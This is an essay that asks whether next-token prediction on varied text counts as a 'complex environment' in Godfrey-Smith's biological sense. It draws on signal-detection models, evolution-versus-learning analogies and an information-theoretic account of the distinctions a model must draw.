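# Whether next-token prediction on diverse text counts as a complex environment

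## Environmental complexity in biology and two ways of training a model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model a large body of existing text, the corpus, and adjust it until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The model's predictions don't affect the text it receives afterwards. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks, where the model's actions affect what it observes next and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

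The environmental complexity thesis, from the philosophy of biology, concerns why minds exist. It holds that flexible behaviour guided by perception evolves because environments vary and no single response suits every condition. A text corpus also varies. It can include court judgments, recipes and chat logs, and a good guess about the next word in one of these is often a bad guess in another. Pretraining might therefore put a model under the same kind of pressure that a varied habitat puts on a species. But the comparison may fail, because an animal's behaviour changes what it encounters next, while a model in pretraining never changes what it reads.

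### Variety that matters to the organism

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) stated the thesis in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." Seth explains the main terms in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*. A thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there, usually by way of selection. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Cognition covers perception, memory, decision making and the internal representation of the world, though Seth complains that the word's meaning shifts in the course of the book. Complexity is heterogeneity, or having many different states: "Something is simple when it is all the same." A lake that freezes every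 winter is more complex in this respect than a spring that stays at one temperature all year.

Godfrey-Smith takes environmental complexity to be necessary but not sufficient for cognition, so many organisms could live in varied surroundings without evolving it. Likewise, showing that text is a complex environment would remove one reason to think that models trained on text couldn't have cognition, but it wouldn't show that they do.

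Not all variety counts as complexity, either. *Adaptive plasticity*, a later chapter of the same book (Godfrey-Smith, 1996), describes an environment that can be in any of several states. The state affects the organism's chances of surviving and reproducing, and the choice that suits one state does not suit another. The organism can't observe the state directly, but it has cues that reach the surface of its body and correlate imperfectly with the conditions that matter to it. Whether it does better by responding to the cue or by doing the same thing every time depends on further conditions. But in any such set-up, the differences that make the environment complex for the organism are the ones that affect how well it does and call for different responses.

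The same place can therefore be complex for one inhabitant and simple for another. Ice on a lake matters a great deal to a duck and perhaps hardly at all to a worm in the mud at the bottom. The biologist Richard Lewontin went further and argued that an environment can't be defined without naming the organism. *Three Kinds of Niche Construction* quotes him as saying that an environment consists of the external conditions that are relevant to the organism because it interacts with them. Ecologists who study whole landscapes use a similar restriction. *What do We Mean by Environmental Heterogeneity* defines heterogeneity as variation in space or time that may influence some biological process.

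Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, use this dependence on the organism to challenge the thesis. Trees, predators and open water become part of an animal's world only once many cells work together as a body that can sense and move at that scale. Their example is an image-forming eye, which works only because its cells keep certain positions relative to one another. They argue that the need to coordinate the body's own contracting tissues may explain the origin of such bodies better than anything outside the body does. If they are right, environmental complexity does not explain the origin of the bodies that give animals access to a complex environment. In *Complexity revisited* (2017), Godfrey-Smith looked back on his book and still saw value in the thesis, but thought it had been a mistake to place it on one side of the general debate between explanations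 from outside the organism and explanations from inside.

A language model's designers give it equipment of this sort too. The model receives a sequence of tokens up to some maximum length. It does not receive typeface or handwriting, so two documents that differ only in these are the same condition for the model. A difference among the tokens adds to the model's environmental complexity only if it bears on what comes next. A corpus of ten million copies of one bus timetable would be a simple environment despite its size.

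Environmental complexity also has limits as an explanation of the internal workings of an organism or a model. Seth borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach. The ant turns right when a clump of sand is on its left and left when one is on its right, and its path looks intricate to anyone who cannot see the clumps. The ant's mechanism is very simple, but the complicated environment makes its behaviour complicated. On Seth's view, the thesis is properly about behaviour and bears on mechanism only indirectly. The same seems true of language models. Varied text may explain why a model's output varies with its input without settling how the model does this.

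### One pretraining step and one episode on a task

In this example, each word of the sentence "The lake froze, so the children skated until dark" is one token. Just before "skated", the model's context, which is all the text so far, is "The lake froze, so the children". From this context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In this case, using invented numbers, it gives 0.30 to "went", 0.20 to "skated" and 0.02 to "swam", and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The next token in the corpus is "skated", so the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the model had given "skated" a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero.

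The model's output is determined by its weights, which are adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. For each weight, the training program then calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Afterwards the model might give "skated" a probability of 0.23 in the same context, for a loss of about 1.47, though a real step would usually be smaller. Its predictions in similar contexts also shift a little.

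The word "froze" is a cue in this example. If the word were "warmed" instead, "swam" would be a better prediction, and a model that ignored the difference would have a higher loss over many such sentences.

The training program then appends the next token from the corpus, regardless of what the model predicted. The model gave "went" the highest probability, but its next context is "The lake froze, so the children skated" because the corpus has "skated". Engineers call this teacher forcing. The model never receives the text that would have followed "went", and a bad guess at one position does not make the next position harder to predict. In practice, the program computes the predictions for all positions in a passage at once rather than word by word, which is possible because no input depends on a prediction. It averages the losses from many passages before it changes the weights.

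*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes pretraining as a task of guessing a hidden word, with rewards and punishments "in a mathematical sense". This description is fair, but the rewards change only the model's weights, not the text.

Now suppose that the same model, after pretraining, has to repair a program. Its first observation is a report that a test has failed because of a division by zero. Its first action is to write a command that opens one of the program's files, and the contents of the file are its next observation. The code averages a list of numbers without checking whether the list is empty, so the model writes an edit and runs the tests again. The old failure is gone, but the edit has caused a new one. The model corrects the edit, the tests pass, and the training program gives a reward of 1. The training program then adjusts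 the weights to make actions like those in this episode more probable.

If the model had opened a different file, it would have read different text. The second failure happened only because of something the model had done. In next-token prediction, the corpus supplies the right token at each step, but here nobody supplied the right action. The reward came once, at the end, so the training program had nothing to strengthen until the model happened to succeed.

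### Whether pretraining is more like evolution or more like learning

The obvious way to compare pretraining with selection in a varied environment is to treat the model's weights as the genotype, since they persist from one context to the next and past performance has shaped them. Each context is then a lifetime, during which the weights stay fixed. The prediction is the behaviour, and lower loss corresponds to higher fitness. Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviour in response to cues. Here, it means that the same weights yield one prediction after "froze" and another after "warmed".

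Some plastic behaviour is still quite rigid. Male fruit flies, for example, start a fixed courtship sequence when they detect the pheromones of a receptive female. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity* reserves the word "flexible" for behaviour whose governing rules can change with experience over a lifetime. The nearest counterpart in a language model is in-context learning, in which the model uses information in its context to adapt to a task without changing its weights. For instance, a model can learn an invented code from a few examples earlier in the text.

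In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take the correspondence between training and evolution literally. They would drop the word "learning" for language models and describe the models as creatures that evolved in environments of pure text. The corpus is a static environment, the demand for accurate prediction is the selection pressure, and each small adjustment of the weights is a mutation. Their motive is to answer an argument against Noam Chomsky, who holds that children have an inborn grammar. Some researchers argue that he is wrong because language models master language without one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that if training is evolution, it corresponds to the prehistory of the species, so it isn't evidence about how children acquire grammar.

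Scott Alexander drew a different analogy in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He describes the human brain as the product of nested optimization loops. The outer loop is evolution, which optimized the genome for survival and reproduction. The genome cannot contain what differs between people or cultures, such as the words of a native language or a particular mother's face. It could in theory encode other things, such as how to walk, but it is too small for them to be worth the space. Evolution instead produced an inner loop, a set of algorithms for learning from experience. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, in which the brain keeps predicting its next sensory input and adjusts its connections towards whatever would have predicted it better. Next-token training corresponds to this inner loop. The AI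 company corresponds to evolution, because it chose a learning algorithm when writing in by hand everything a model needs to know would have been inefficient. On this reading, the weights are like the connections in a brain and pretraining is like an education.

Alexander's alignment has a good deal in its favor. What happens in one context directly changes the weights that the model brings to later contexts, whereas an animal's experiences do not rewrite the genes it passes on. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro partly concede this when they call the model's architecture, the fixed plan of its calculations, a "digital genome" that constrains what training can find. If the architecture is the genome, the weights must be something that develops later. They also define learning as gradual accretion that depends fully on external exposure, which describes pretraining fairly well. Pretraining fits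 badly with their definition of evolution as blind variation and environmental selection over populations across generations.

Natural selection fits pretraining badly, first because mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, while in pretraining the program calculates which way to move each weight before moving it. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro write of configurations that predict badly and lose out to better ones, but the program keeps revising a single set of weights, so there are no rival configurations.

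Grzankowski and colleagues compare learning to evolution more carefully. They imagine a learner that picks a response at random and increases that response's learning weight when it succeeds. If we read the weights as the shares of different types in a population, and the payoffs as fitness, the same process describes natural selection. They apply this to next-token prediction, where the parallel seems to hold only in part. In pretraining, the corpus supplies the answer and the update favours it whatever the model would have picked, so the model does not have to try a token and see how it does. The parallel is closer for the program-repair episode, in which the model had to try something before it could get any reward.

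But the fact that training steps are directed probably matters little to the question about environmental complexity. Direction affects how fast training reaches a result and by what route, while the thesis concerns what is advantageous in a varied environment. If responding to a cue lowers the average loss, a directed process should move towards doing so at least as readily as an undirected one.

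The lack of a population matters more. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Complex individuals, complex populations*, treats populations, as well as individuals, as systems that can respond to environmental complexity. A plant species might include one type that thrives in wet years and another that thrives in dry years, with neither type being flexible. A pretraining run usually has a single lineage, one set of weights that must deal with every context, and this ought to increase the pressure on the individual model to be flexible. (Developers do sometimes train several candidates and keep the best, which is a very limited kind of population.) But a lone lineage also has no mates, rivals or predators, which make up a large part of what many animals have to respond to.

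Alexander's comparison also has weaknesses. Genes give a newborn animal a great deal to start with, while a model's weights start as random numbers, so pretraining may have to do some of the work of evolution as well as that of education. A brain's input also depends partly on where the animal looks and walks, whereas a model in pretraining doesn't choose the text it predicts. This is one reason the match between the two kinds of prediction is, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, very close but not exact.

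The choice between the two readings matters more to linguists than it does here, because the comparison with environmental complexity depends only on what the readings share. On both, a slow process adjusts the weights according to how well past predictions went, and within each context the fixed weights respond to the cues present. The evolutionary labels are more convenient because they separate what is built into the weights from what the model does with a cue, but they don't mean that language models literally evolved.

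### Variety and feedback

Animals almost always get variety together with feedback, the influence of a system's outputs on its own later inputs. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, shows that feedback is hard to avoid even in a simulated world that appears to have none. Food stays in the same places and reappears as soon as an agent eats it. The agents can only move and eat. They cannot sense one another, and no two can occupy the same site. But when an agent moves to a site that a neighbour might have used, the neighbour goes somewhere else, which changes the sites available to the first agent. Bedau concludes that organisms that only move about will almost inevitably change their own environments.

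He also notes that Godfrey-Smith's mathematical model of plasticity leaves all of this out. In that model, the environment is fixed and each organism faces it alone. The model therefore describes pretraining better than it describes most animals' lives, and at least one formal argument for the value of flexible behaviour does not rely on feedback.

The history of the thesis suggests an objection to treating text as an environment. Seth recounts Godfrey-Smith's contrast between Herbert Spencer and John Dewey. Spencer thought that life continuously adjusts internal relations to external ones, so that an organism comes to bear the imprint of its environment's pattern. Dewey thought that organisms solve a problem by intervening in the processes that caused it. Godfrey-Smith prefers Dewey's view. A model in pretraining looks a lot like Spencer's organism, since it can only take on the pattern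 of its corpus. Someone who thinks that minds are chiefly for changing one's circumstances therefore has a reason to doubt that any amount of text could substitute for a habitat.

Training can provide either variety or feedback without the other. A program that learns to balance one pole in one unchanging simulator gets constant feedback but very little variety. A model in pretraining gets what looks like enormous variety but no feedback, because its predictions never change what it reads next. The question of whether text counts as a complex environment therefore has two parts. The first is whether text supplies the relevant kind of variety, meaning conditions that call for different predictions, with cues in the context to indicate which condition holds. The second is whether the lack of feedback affects the resulting behaviour.

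## When a varied environment favours flexible behaviour

Flexible behaviour is worth having only when conditions vary, different conditions reward different responses, the cues to those conditions are reliable enough, and sensing the cues takes little enough effort. Suppose a lake freezes in some winters and stays open in others, and a duck can either spend the winter there or fly south. If flying south had no drawbacks, the duck could leave every autumn without needing to know what sort of winter was coming. If nothing in autumn indicated what the winter would be like, the duck couldn't match its choice to the weather. And if noticing the cues took a great deal of energy, the duck might do better to leave every year.

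### When to ignore a cue

The simplest case of the problem in Godfrey-Smith's chapter on adaptive plasticity has two environmental states and two options, each better in a different state.

The duck's situation has this form, and we can use invented numbers to see how the answer depends on the cue. The lake freezes in 30% of winters. A duck that stays when the lake freezes loses 10 units of fitness (expected success in surviving and reproducing) compared with leaving. A duck that leaves when the lake stays open loses 2 units compared with staying. A duck that always stays therefore loses an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units per winter, and one that always leaves loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the duck has to do the same thing every year, it should leave.

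Now suppose that a cold October comes before 90% of freezing winters and 20% of open ones. A duck that leaves only after a cold October gets caught by the ice in a tenth of the freezing winters and so loses an average of 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 units. It also makes a needless journey in a fifth of the open winters and so loses another 0.28. The total loss is 0.58, much less than 1.4, so the duck should use the cue.

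A weaker cue is useless to the duck if it changes the odds of a freeze without changing which option is best. If a cold October comes before 60% of freezing winters and 40% of open ones, the chance of a freeze is 39% after a cold October and 22% after a mild one. The duck that relies on this cue loses 1.76 units in an average winter, more than the duck that always leaves, because leaving is the better choice even at a 22% risk of ice.

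In this calculation, the cue's reliability is fixed and only the losses from wrong decisions count. Godfrey-Smith makes the same two assumptions in the chapter on plasticity and drops both in the next one, *The signal detection model* (1996), where organisms can affect how reliable their cues are and the mechanisms that make flexibility possible have drawbacks of their own. He borrows the mathematics from signal detection theory, which applies the statistics of decision making to perception.

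### Adding the cost of a sensor

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, use the same theory to work out when animals that respond to cues can spread through a population that ignores cues. Their example is the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which escapes predators by swimming rapidly. Its touch receptors sometimes mislead it. Failing to flee from a predator can be fatal, and fleeing from nothing wastes energy.

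Each encounter has one of four outcomes, each with a payoff in expected lifetime fitness. When a predator is present, which happens with probability p, fleeing is a hit (payoff vh) and staying put is a miss (vm). When there is no predator, fleeing is a false alarm (vf) and staying put is a correct rejection (vc). Hits are better than misses, and correct rejections are better than false alarms.

The jellyfish feels a touch of some intensity. When there is no predator, the intensity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When there is a predator, the curve has the same shape but its mean is y. This y is the sensor's discrimination, or how well it separates the two cases. At y = 0 the touch gives no information about whether there is a predator, and at y = 4 the curves hardly overlap. Each unit of discrimination lowers the jellyfish's fitness by k, whether or not it ever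 meets a predator.

The jellyfish flees if the touch is stronger than a threshold, t. Φ(z) stands for the probability that a draw from a bell curve centred on 0, with standard deviation 1, falls below z. When there is no predator, the jellyfish correctly stays put with probability Φ(t). When there is one, it misses it with probability Φ(t − y). Its expected fitness is therefore:

p[vh(1 − Φ(t − y)) + vmΦ(t − y)] + (1 − p)[vf(1 − Φ(t)) + vcΦ(t)] − ky

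Its rival has no sensor and always flees, like a jellyfish that constantly swims briskly. The rival's fitness is p × vh + (1 − p) × vf. (Turner and colleagues assume that always fleeing beats always staying, and show that this loses no generality.) Subtracting the rival's fitness leaves the condition under which the cue user does better:

(1 − p)(vc − vf)Φ(t) − p(vh − vm)Φ(t − y) > ky

The first term is what the cue user gains by resting when no predator is around, and the second is what it loses by resting when a predator is there. For flexible behaviour to be favoured, the difference has to exceed what the animal gives up to have the sensor. Apart from the sensor, this is the same comparison as in the duck example.

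Two changes of variable make the condition easier to use. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the centres of the two curves, at y/2, and the bias x = t − y/2 measures how far the animal's actual threshold is from there. A jellyfish with a negative x flees on weak evidence, which Turner and colleagues call being gullible. One with a positive x is fastidious and waits for strong evidence. The second change is to divide everything by p(vh − vm), the cost of missing predators weighted by how often they are present. This gives two new quantities:

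γ = (1 − p)(vc − vf) / [p(vh − vm)]

κ = k / [p(vh − vm)]

γ is the ratio of the cost of false alarms to the cost of misses, with each cost weighted by how often the occasion for that error arises. κ is the cost of a unit of discrimination on the new scale. The cue user can invade when:

γΦ(x + y/2) − Φ(x − y/2) > κy

Turner and colleagues measure environmental complexity with γ, which lies between 0 and 1 because they assume that misses are the worse error overall. When γ is close to 1, both errors matter about equally, so the animal has good reason to match its behaviour to the state. When γ is close to 0, avoiding predators matters far more than saving energy, and they call such an environment regular. This measure is narrower than the ordinary idea of variety, because the environment has exactly two states at every value of γ and only the relative importance of the two errors changes.

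### A worked example

With a sensor of y = 2 and no bias (x = 0), the jellyfish misses 16% of predators and gives a false alarm in 16% of encounters without one. In a complex environment with γ = 0.8, the left side of the condition is 0.8 × Φ(1) − Φ(−1), or 0.8 × 0.841 − 0.159, which is about 0.51. This must exceed 2κ, so the cue user can invade if κ is below about 0.26. With γ = 0.2, the left side shrinks to about 0.01 and κ has to be below about 0.005. The limit on κ is more than fifty times lower, even though the sensor's error rates are the same.

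A bias of x = −1 helps in the regular environment. The left side becomes 0.2 × Φ(0) − Φ(−2), or about 0.077, and the jellyfish can tolerate a κ of about 0.04, eight times as much as without the bias.

| γ | Bias x | Left side of the condition when y = 2 | Highest affordable κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.077 | 0.04 |
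| 0.2 | +1 | −0.30 | none |

Because κ depends on the cost of a miss, the unscaled cost k gives a fairer comparison between environments. Suppose predators are present in 20% of encounters, a false alarm costs 2 units and a miss costs 10. Then γ = (0.8 × 2)/(0.2 × 10) = 0.8. If predators become four times as deadly, so that a miss costs 40, γ falls to 0.2. The highest k at which discrimination is still worthwhile for the unbiased jellyfish falls from about 0.51 per unit of discrimination to 0.04. With the bias, the limit after the change is about 0.31.

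The biased jellyfish is wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the unbiased jellyfish. It misses only 2% of predators, but it flees in half of the encounters without one. It still does better because nearly all of its mistakes are fleeing when there is no predator, which does less harm than missing one. When some mistakes do more harm than others, the strategy that makes the fewest mistakes isn't always the best one.

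The bias has to suit the environment, though. The same bias of −1 is a disadvantage when γ = 0.8, where false alarms are almost as harmful as misses. At γ = 0.2, a jellyfish with a bias of +1 does worse than one that always flees, even if using the sensor carries no penalty.

### What regularity contributes

The example partly supports the environmental complexity thesis. A higher γ lets cue users succeed with worse sensors, higher costs and a wider range of biases. But a regular environment only restricts which cue users can initially succeed; it doesn't rule out cue use. Turner and colleagues think most real environments are at least moderately regular, because one outcome usually matters more than the others. A new mutant is likely to have a poor sensor and an arbitrary threshold, but it can succeed in a regular environment if its threshold happens to guard against the more harmful error.

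Regularity can even favour better sensors in an animal that already has them. In the model, the best bias depends on the difference between the two error costs, while the best level of discrimination depends on their sum. Deadlier predators increase both, so selection favours a sharper sense of touch together with a stronger tendency to flee whatever the touch indicates. Turner and colleagues suggest that this may explain mosquitoes that specialise in biting humans, which detect human odour very reliably and have a strong tendency to attack when they smell it.

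The same change in the environment can improve cue use or eliminate it, depending on how good the animals' sensors already are. Turner and colleagues start one population in an environment with γ = 0.86 and then make its predators deadlier, which lowers γ to 0.43. If the animals' sensors are already good enough to control their errors, selection improves the sensors further. Otherwise, animals that always flee replace them. Complexity therefore matters most for getting cue use started. After that, a lineage can keep and even improve it in a less complex environment.

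In this model, the jellyfish inherits its threshold and never learns. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, ask when it is better to learn a response than to be born with it. They argue that learning can be favoured even if the environment doesn't change between generations, because an animal may face more kinds of challenge than it can store innate responses to. They measure complexity by the number of distinct challenges. Biologists had generally thought that learning needs both change between generations and predictability within a lifetime.

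Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of challenge, all equally common in the long run, and an animal can remember the responses to 20 of them. If all 20 responses are innate, they cover 2% of its encounters. If the animal instead learns and forgets, it can use the same 20 places in memory for the challenges it currently faces. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, challenges come in blocks, and the animal forgets a learned response if it goes too long without meeting the challenge again. If each block contained ten kinds of challenge and lasted a long time, and the animal took 20 steps to forget, it would remember a response to the current challenge about 88% of the time. If the block changed at every step, that would fall to about 2%, and learning would have no advantage over innate responses. Learning has an advantage only when there are many kinds of challenge overall but the same ones recur often enough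 in the short run. Researchers have also looked for this combination in the training data of transformers, the neural networks behind most language models.

The two measures of complexity can give different results. An environment with 1,000 challenges, one of them far more important than the rest, is complex by Dridi and Lehmann's measure but may be quite regular in Turner and colleagues' sense. The answer for text could likewise depend on whether we count its different conditions or measure how much a model loses by treating them alike.

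### Evidence from living things and the origin of bodies

These models show that varied conditions can favour flexible behaviour, not that they did. Some evidence comes from bacteria. Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, argues that the thesis is useful for organisms without nervous systems. She uses some of the systems that bacteria have for detecting and responding to signals as a proxy for the complexity of their behaviour. Microbiologists already treat a large number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign that it lives in a complex environment, but Lyon cautions that the number alone is not always a reliable guide to behaviour. Using the same protein count to measure both habitat and behaviour would also be circular, so a proper test of whether their complexity goes together would need a separate measure of the habitat.

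*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity* reports that the most flexible animal behaviour occurs in vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods, which evolved complex nervous systems independently. This connects flexible behaviour with a certain kind of body and brain, but it doesn't establish that a varied environment produced them. Keijzer and Arnellos raise this objection and look to the body's internal coordination for an explanation instead.

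They think early animals moved by contracting sheets of connected cells. To squirt water out of a balloon-like body, for instance, an animal has to contract a large part of the body at once while controlling the opening. Nervous systems may have evolved to coordinate this. Since a contraction in one place stretches cells elsewhere, such a body would also detect its own movements and anything that pressed against it, and its senses could have developed from there.

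Sponges have contractile tissue and can expel sediment with it, but they have no nerve cells, and a signal can take half an hour to an hour to travel through the body. Jellyfish have muscles and nerves and can make fast, coordinated movements. Keijzer and Arnellos suggest that such a body may have been an advantage because it could take in larger pieces of food, even food that was just lying around. An animal could have benefited from this in a fairly uniform environment. If so, the main problem that early nervous systems solved was the internal one of coordinating the body's movements.

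The model of Turner and colleagues doesn't answer this objection, because their jellyfish can already swim. Even the one that ignores all cues swims constantly. The model explains when such an animal would benefit from connecting touch to swimming, but it assumes the animal already has muscles.

Keijzer and Arnellos describe their account as preliminary and consistent with the thesis, though in some tension with it. They also suggest that the thesis could be defended by showing that eating large food items involves environmental complexity after all. In his 2017 reply, Godfrey-Smith made a concession and stopped tying the thesis to explanations from outside the organism. He found the same criticism of that tie in Kim Sterelny's 1997 review of his book. Without it, he can accept that internal coordination played a large part in producing animal bodies and still hold that cognition helps animals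 deal with varied conditions, although the thesis then explains less about where cognition came from.

This objection is weaker for language models, because their designers supply the equipment for responding to cues before training begins. The remaining question is whether varied text favours using that equipment.

### Behaviour that doesn't affect what comes next

In the models described so far, the state of the environment doesn't depend on what the organism does. The duck's decision doesn't affect the winter. For the jellyfish, p is the same whether it always flees, never flees or responds to touch. Fleeing changes the jellyfish's payoff from the present encounter, but not the chance that the next one will involve a predator. Dridi and Lehmann's animal likewise gets its next challenge at random, whether or not it handled the last one well.

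Real animals can change the conditions they face. A jellyfish that flees, for example, ends up in different water, where there may be fewer predators. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that repeated fleeing can drain an animal's energy and change its later decisions, and that animals sometimes act to gather information, but they leave both out of their analysis. In these models, responding to cues therefore helps only because it lets the animal match its behaviour to conditions it didn't cause.

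The clearest case is a model in which organisms survive by prediction alone, described by Seoane and Solé (2017) in *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life*. The organisms, called bit guessers, live in an environment made of a string of ones and zeros. A guesser starts at a random position and tries to guess each bit in turn. It loses c with every guess and gains r when the guess is correct, so it survives if, on average, the fraction of its guesses that are correct is higher than c/r. If c is 0.6 and r is 1, for example, it has to be right more than 60% of the time.

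The simplest guesser always guesses the most common bit in its environment. A more complex one stores a longer sequence. It begins with the most common bit, and if that is right, it guesses the bit that most often comes next, and so on. After a mistake, it restarts the sequence.

Suppose the string alternates between 1 and 0. The one-bit guesser always guesses 1 and is right half the time, so it dies if it needs 60%. A two-bit guesser stores the sequence 1, 0. If it starts at a 1, both of its guesses are right. If it starts at a 0, its first guess is wrong, so it begins again with 1, which is right. On average it is right 75% of the time, so it survives. Unlike the one-bit guesser, it can use the bit it has just seen as a cue to the next one.

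Seoane and Solé use random strings of limited length rather than neat patterns. A 20-bit string can contain only a small fraction of the 1,024 possible ten-bit sequences, so a guesser with enough memory can partly predict the ones that occur. Seoane and Solé find that whenever the required success rate is above 50%, there are environments in which complex guessers survive and simple ones don't. This advantage shrinks as the strings get longer. An infinitely long random string has as much variety as a string of bits can have, but earlier bits give no information about later ones, so all guessers do equally well, whatever their memory.

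Complex guessers don't always outcompete simpler ones in predictable environments either. When Seoane and Solé made guessers of different sizes compete, the larger ones had to accumulate more reward before they could reproduce. The simpler guessers took over the short strings, where the larger ones' extra correct guesses didn't make up for this requirement. The larger ones did better in longer strings, up to the length at which no guesser could survive.

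A bit guesser is in a very similar position to a language model in pretraining. Each guess is compared with a bit that was already there, and has no effect on the next bit. Seoane and Solé describe the guessers as interacting with the environment "in a passive way". Unlike the guessers, a language model gives probabilities rather than single guesses, and it has to learn. Seoane and Solé build a nearly optimal guess into each guesser, so their results concern which abilities are useful, not how a guesser might acquire them.

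Seoane and Solé then add simple feedback: a correct guess uses up the reward at that position for a while. Guessers in very short strings now exhaust the reward they live on, and simple guessers can survive only in strings of intermediate length. Complex guessers had already outlived simple ones before this change. Even with the feedback, a guess changes only how much reward is left, not the ones and zeros in the string.

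## What predicting text rewards a model for distinguishing

The two-bit guesser in Seoane and Solé's model outlives the one-bit guesser because it responds differently after a 1 than after a 0. A language model has far more conditions to tell apart, and we can calculate how much each distinction lowers its loss.

Suppose a story is set beside a lake that is equally likely to be frozen or open, and the text reads "On the lake, the children". If the lake is frozen, the next token is "skated" with probability 0.9 and "swam" with probability 0.1. If it is open, the probabilities are reversed. A model that makes the same prediction in both cases does best by giving each word probability 0.5, which results in an average loss of 1 bit. (Losses in bits use base-2 logarithms. The loss of 1.61 in the earlier example used natural logarithms and equals 2.32 bits.) A model that makes the right prediction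 for each case has an average loss of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Telling the two cases apart therefore lowers the average loss in this context by about 0.53 bits. No model can avoid the remaining 0.47 bits, because the next word varies even when the state of the lake doesn't.

### The cost of merging two states

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a general version of this calculation:

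L*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

- W is the state of the world, one of a finite number of states that each have some probability. In the example, it is "frozen" or "open".
- C is the context and Y is the next token.
- p is the encoding, a rule that gives every state a code, and X is the code of the actual state. If two states have the same code, the encoding merges them.
- L*(p) is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach if it has the context and the code but not the state itself.
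- H(Y | C, W) is the irreducible entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token that remains for a predictor with both the context and the state.
- I(Y; W | C, X) is the conditional mutual information, or how much the exact state would further reduce the uncertainty of a predictor that already has the context and the code.

In the lake example, the irreducible entropy is 0.47 bits for every encoding. The second term is 0.53 bits if the encoding merges the two states and zero if it separates them.

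The proof starts with a single context and a group of states that share a code. The predictor must make the same prediction for every state in the group. When the true distribution is P and the prediction is q, the average loss is the entropy of P plus a penalty for the mismatch between P and q, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The prediction that minimises the total penalty over the group is the average of the states' own distributions, weighted by how probable the states are. In the example, this average is 0.5 for each word. With these best predictions, the loss equals H(Y | C, X), the uncertainty that remains given the context and the code. By the chain rule for entropy, this equals H(Y | C, X, W) + I(Y; W | C, X). The state determines the code, so the code adds no information once the state is known, and H(Y | C, X, W) equals H(Y | C, W). Substituting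 this gives the formula.

The second term is zero only if merged states have the same next-token distribution in practically every context that occurs in training. So an encoding reaches the lowest possible loss if and only if it separates every pair of states whose next-token distributions differ in the training contexts. Dalla Riva notes that the proof uses standard information theory. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) applies the same identity to models that predict what a computer screen will show after a user's action. The best model that has only the current screen falls short of the best model with the full history by the conditional mutual information between the history and the next screen.

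A language model has no explicit list of codes, so Dalla Riva defines its encoding by its behaviour. Each state comes with a piece of text as evidence for it, and two states share a code if the model makes the same predictions with either piece of text in practically every training context. This definition fits the point about Simon's ant, because it depends on which differences affect the output and leaves open how the model represents them.

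### More kinds of text, more distinctions

Dalla Riva defines the ecological complexity of training data as the number of groups of states that the training contexts distinguish. This is very close to what biologists mean by environmental complexity, since it counts conditions as different only when they require different predictions.

Adding new kinds of text to a corpus can only increase the number of distinctions that help a model predict it, or leave that number unchanged. A corpus of weather reports gives a model no reason to distinguish one chess position from another. If the developers add records of chess games, distinguishing positions improves the model's predictions, and distinguishing warm fronts from cold ones still does too. But the new text also dilutes the old, so each distinction matters less on average. If weather reports shrink from the whole corpus to 1% of it, telling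 warm fronts from cold ones reduces the loss per token by only a hundredth as much as before.

A similar argument came up earlier in the psychology of perception. Some researchers had argued from evolutionary models that natural selection favours senses that represent only how useful things are, not what they are like. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, replied that one perceptual system has to serve many goals. A stick can be firewood or a weapon, and it looks the same whichever the person needs. In their simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception shrank as the number of independent goals grew. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, turned this into a mathematical theory in which selection preserves exactly the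 distinctions an organism's tasks require.

Language models fit the assumption of a single shared system well, because the same weights predict both recipes and court judgments. If predicting any of these texts well requires a distinction, lacking it raises the model's loss. But a small model may have no setting of its weights that separates all the groups, in which case some excess loss is inevitable.

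### Distinctions that save very little

In a real corpus, the state of a lake would rarely affect the next word. If it mattered in one context in a thousand, distinguishing the two states would save about 0.0005 bits per token on average.

Training might not preserve a distinction that saves so little. Dalla Riva models a preference for simple encodings by adding a penalty to the loss equal to β times the entropy of the codes. The penalty is higher for an encoding that has more codes and uses them more evenly. Splitting a group of states in two is worthwhile only if the average saving is greater than β times the entropy of the split, which is 1 bit when the two halves are equally likely. The split would be worthwhile for any β below 0.53 if every context depended on the lake, but only for β below about 0.0005 if one context in a thousand did.

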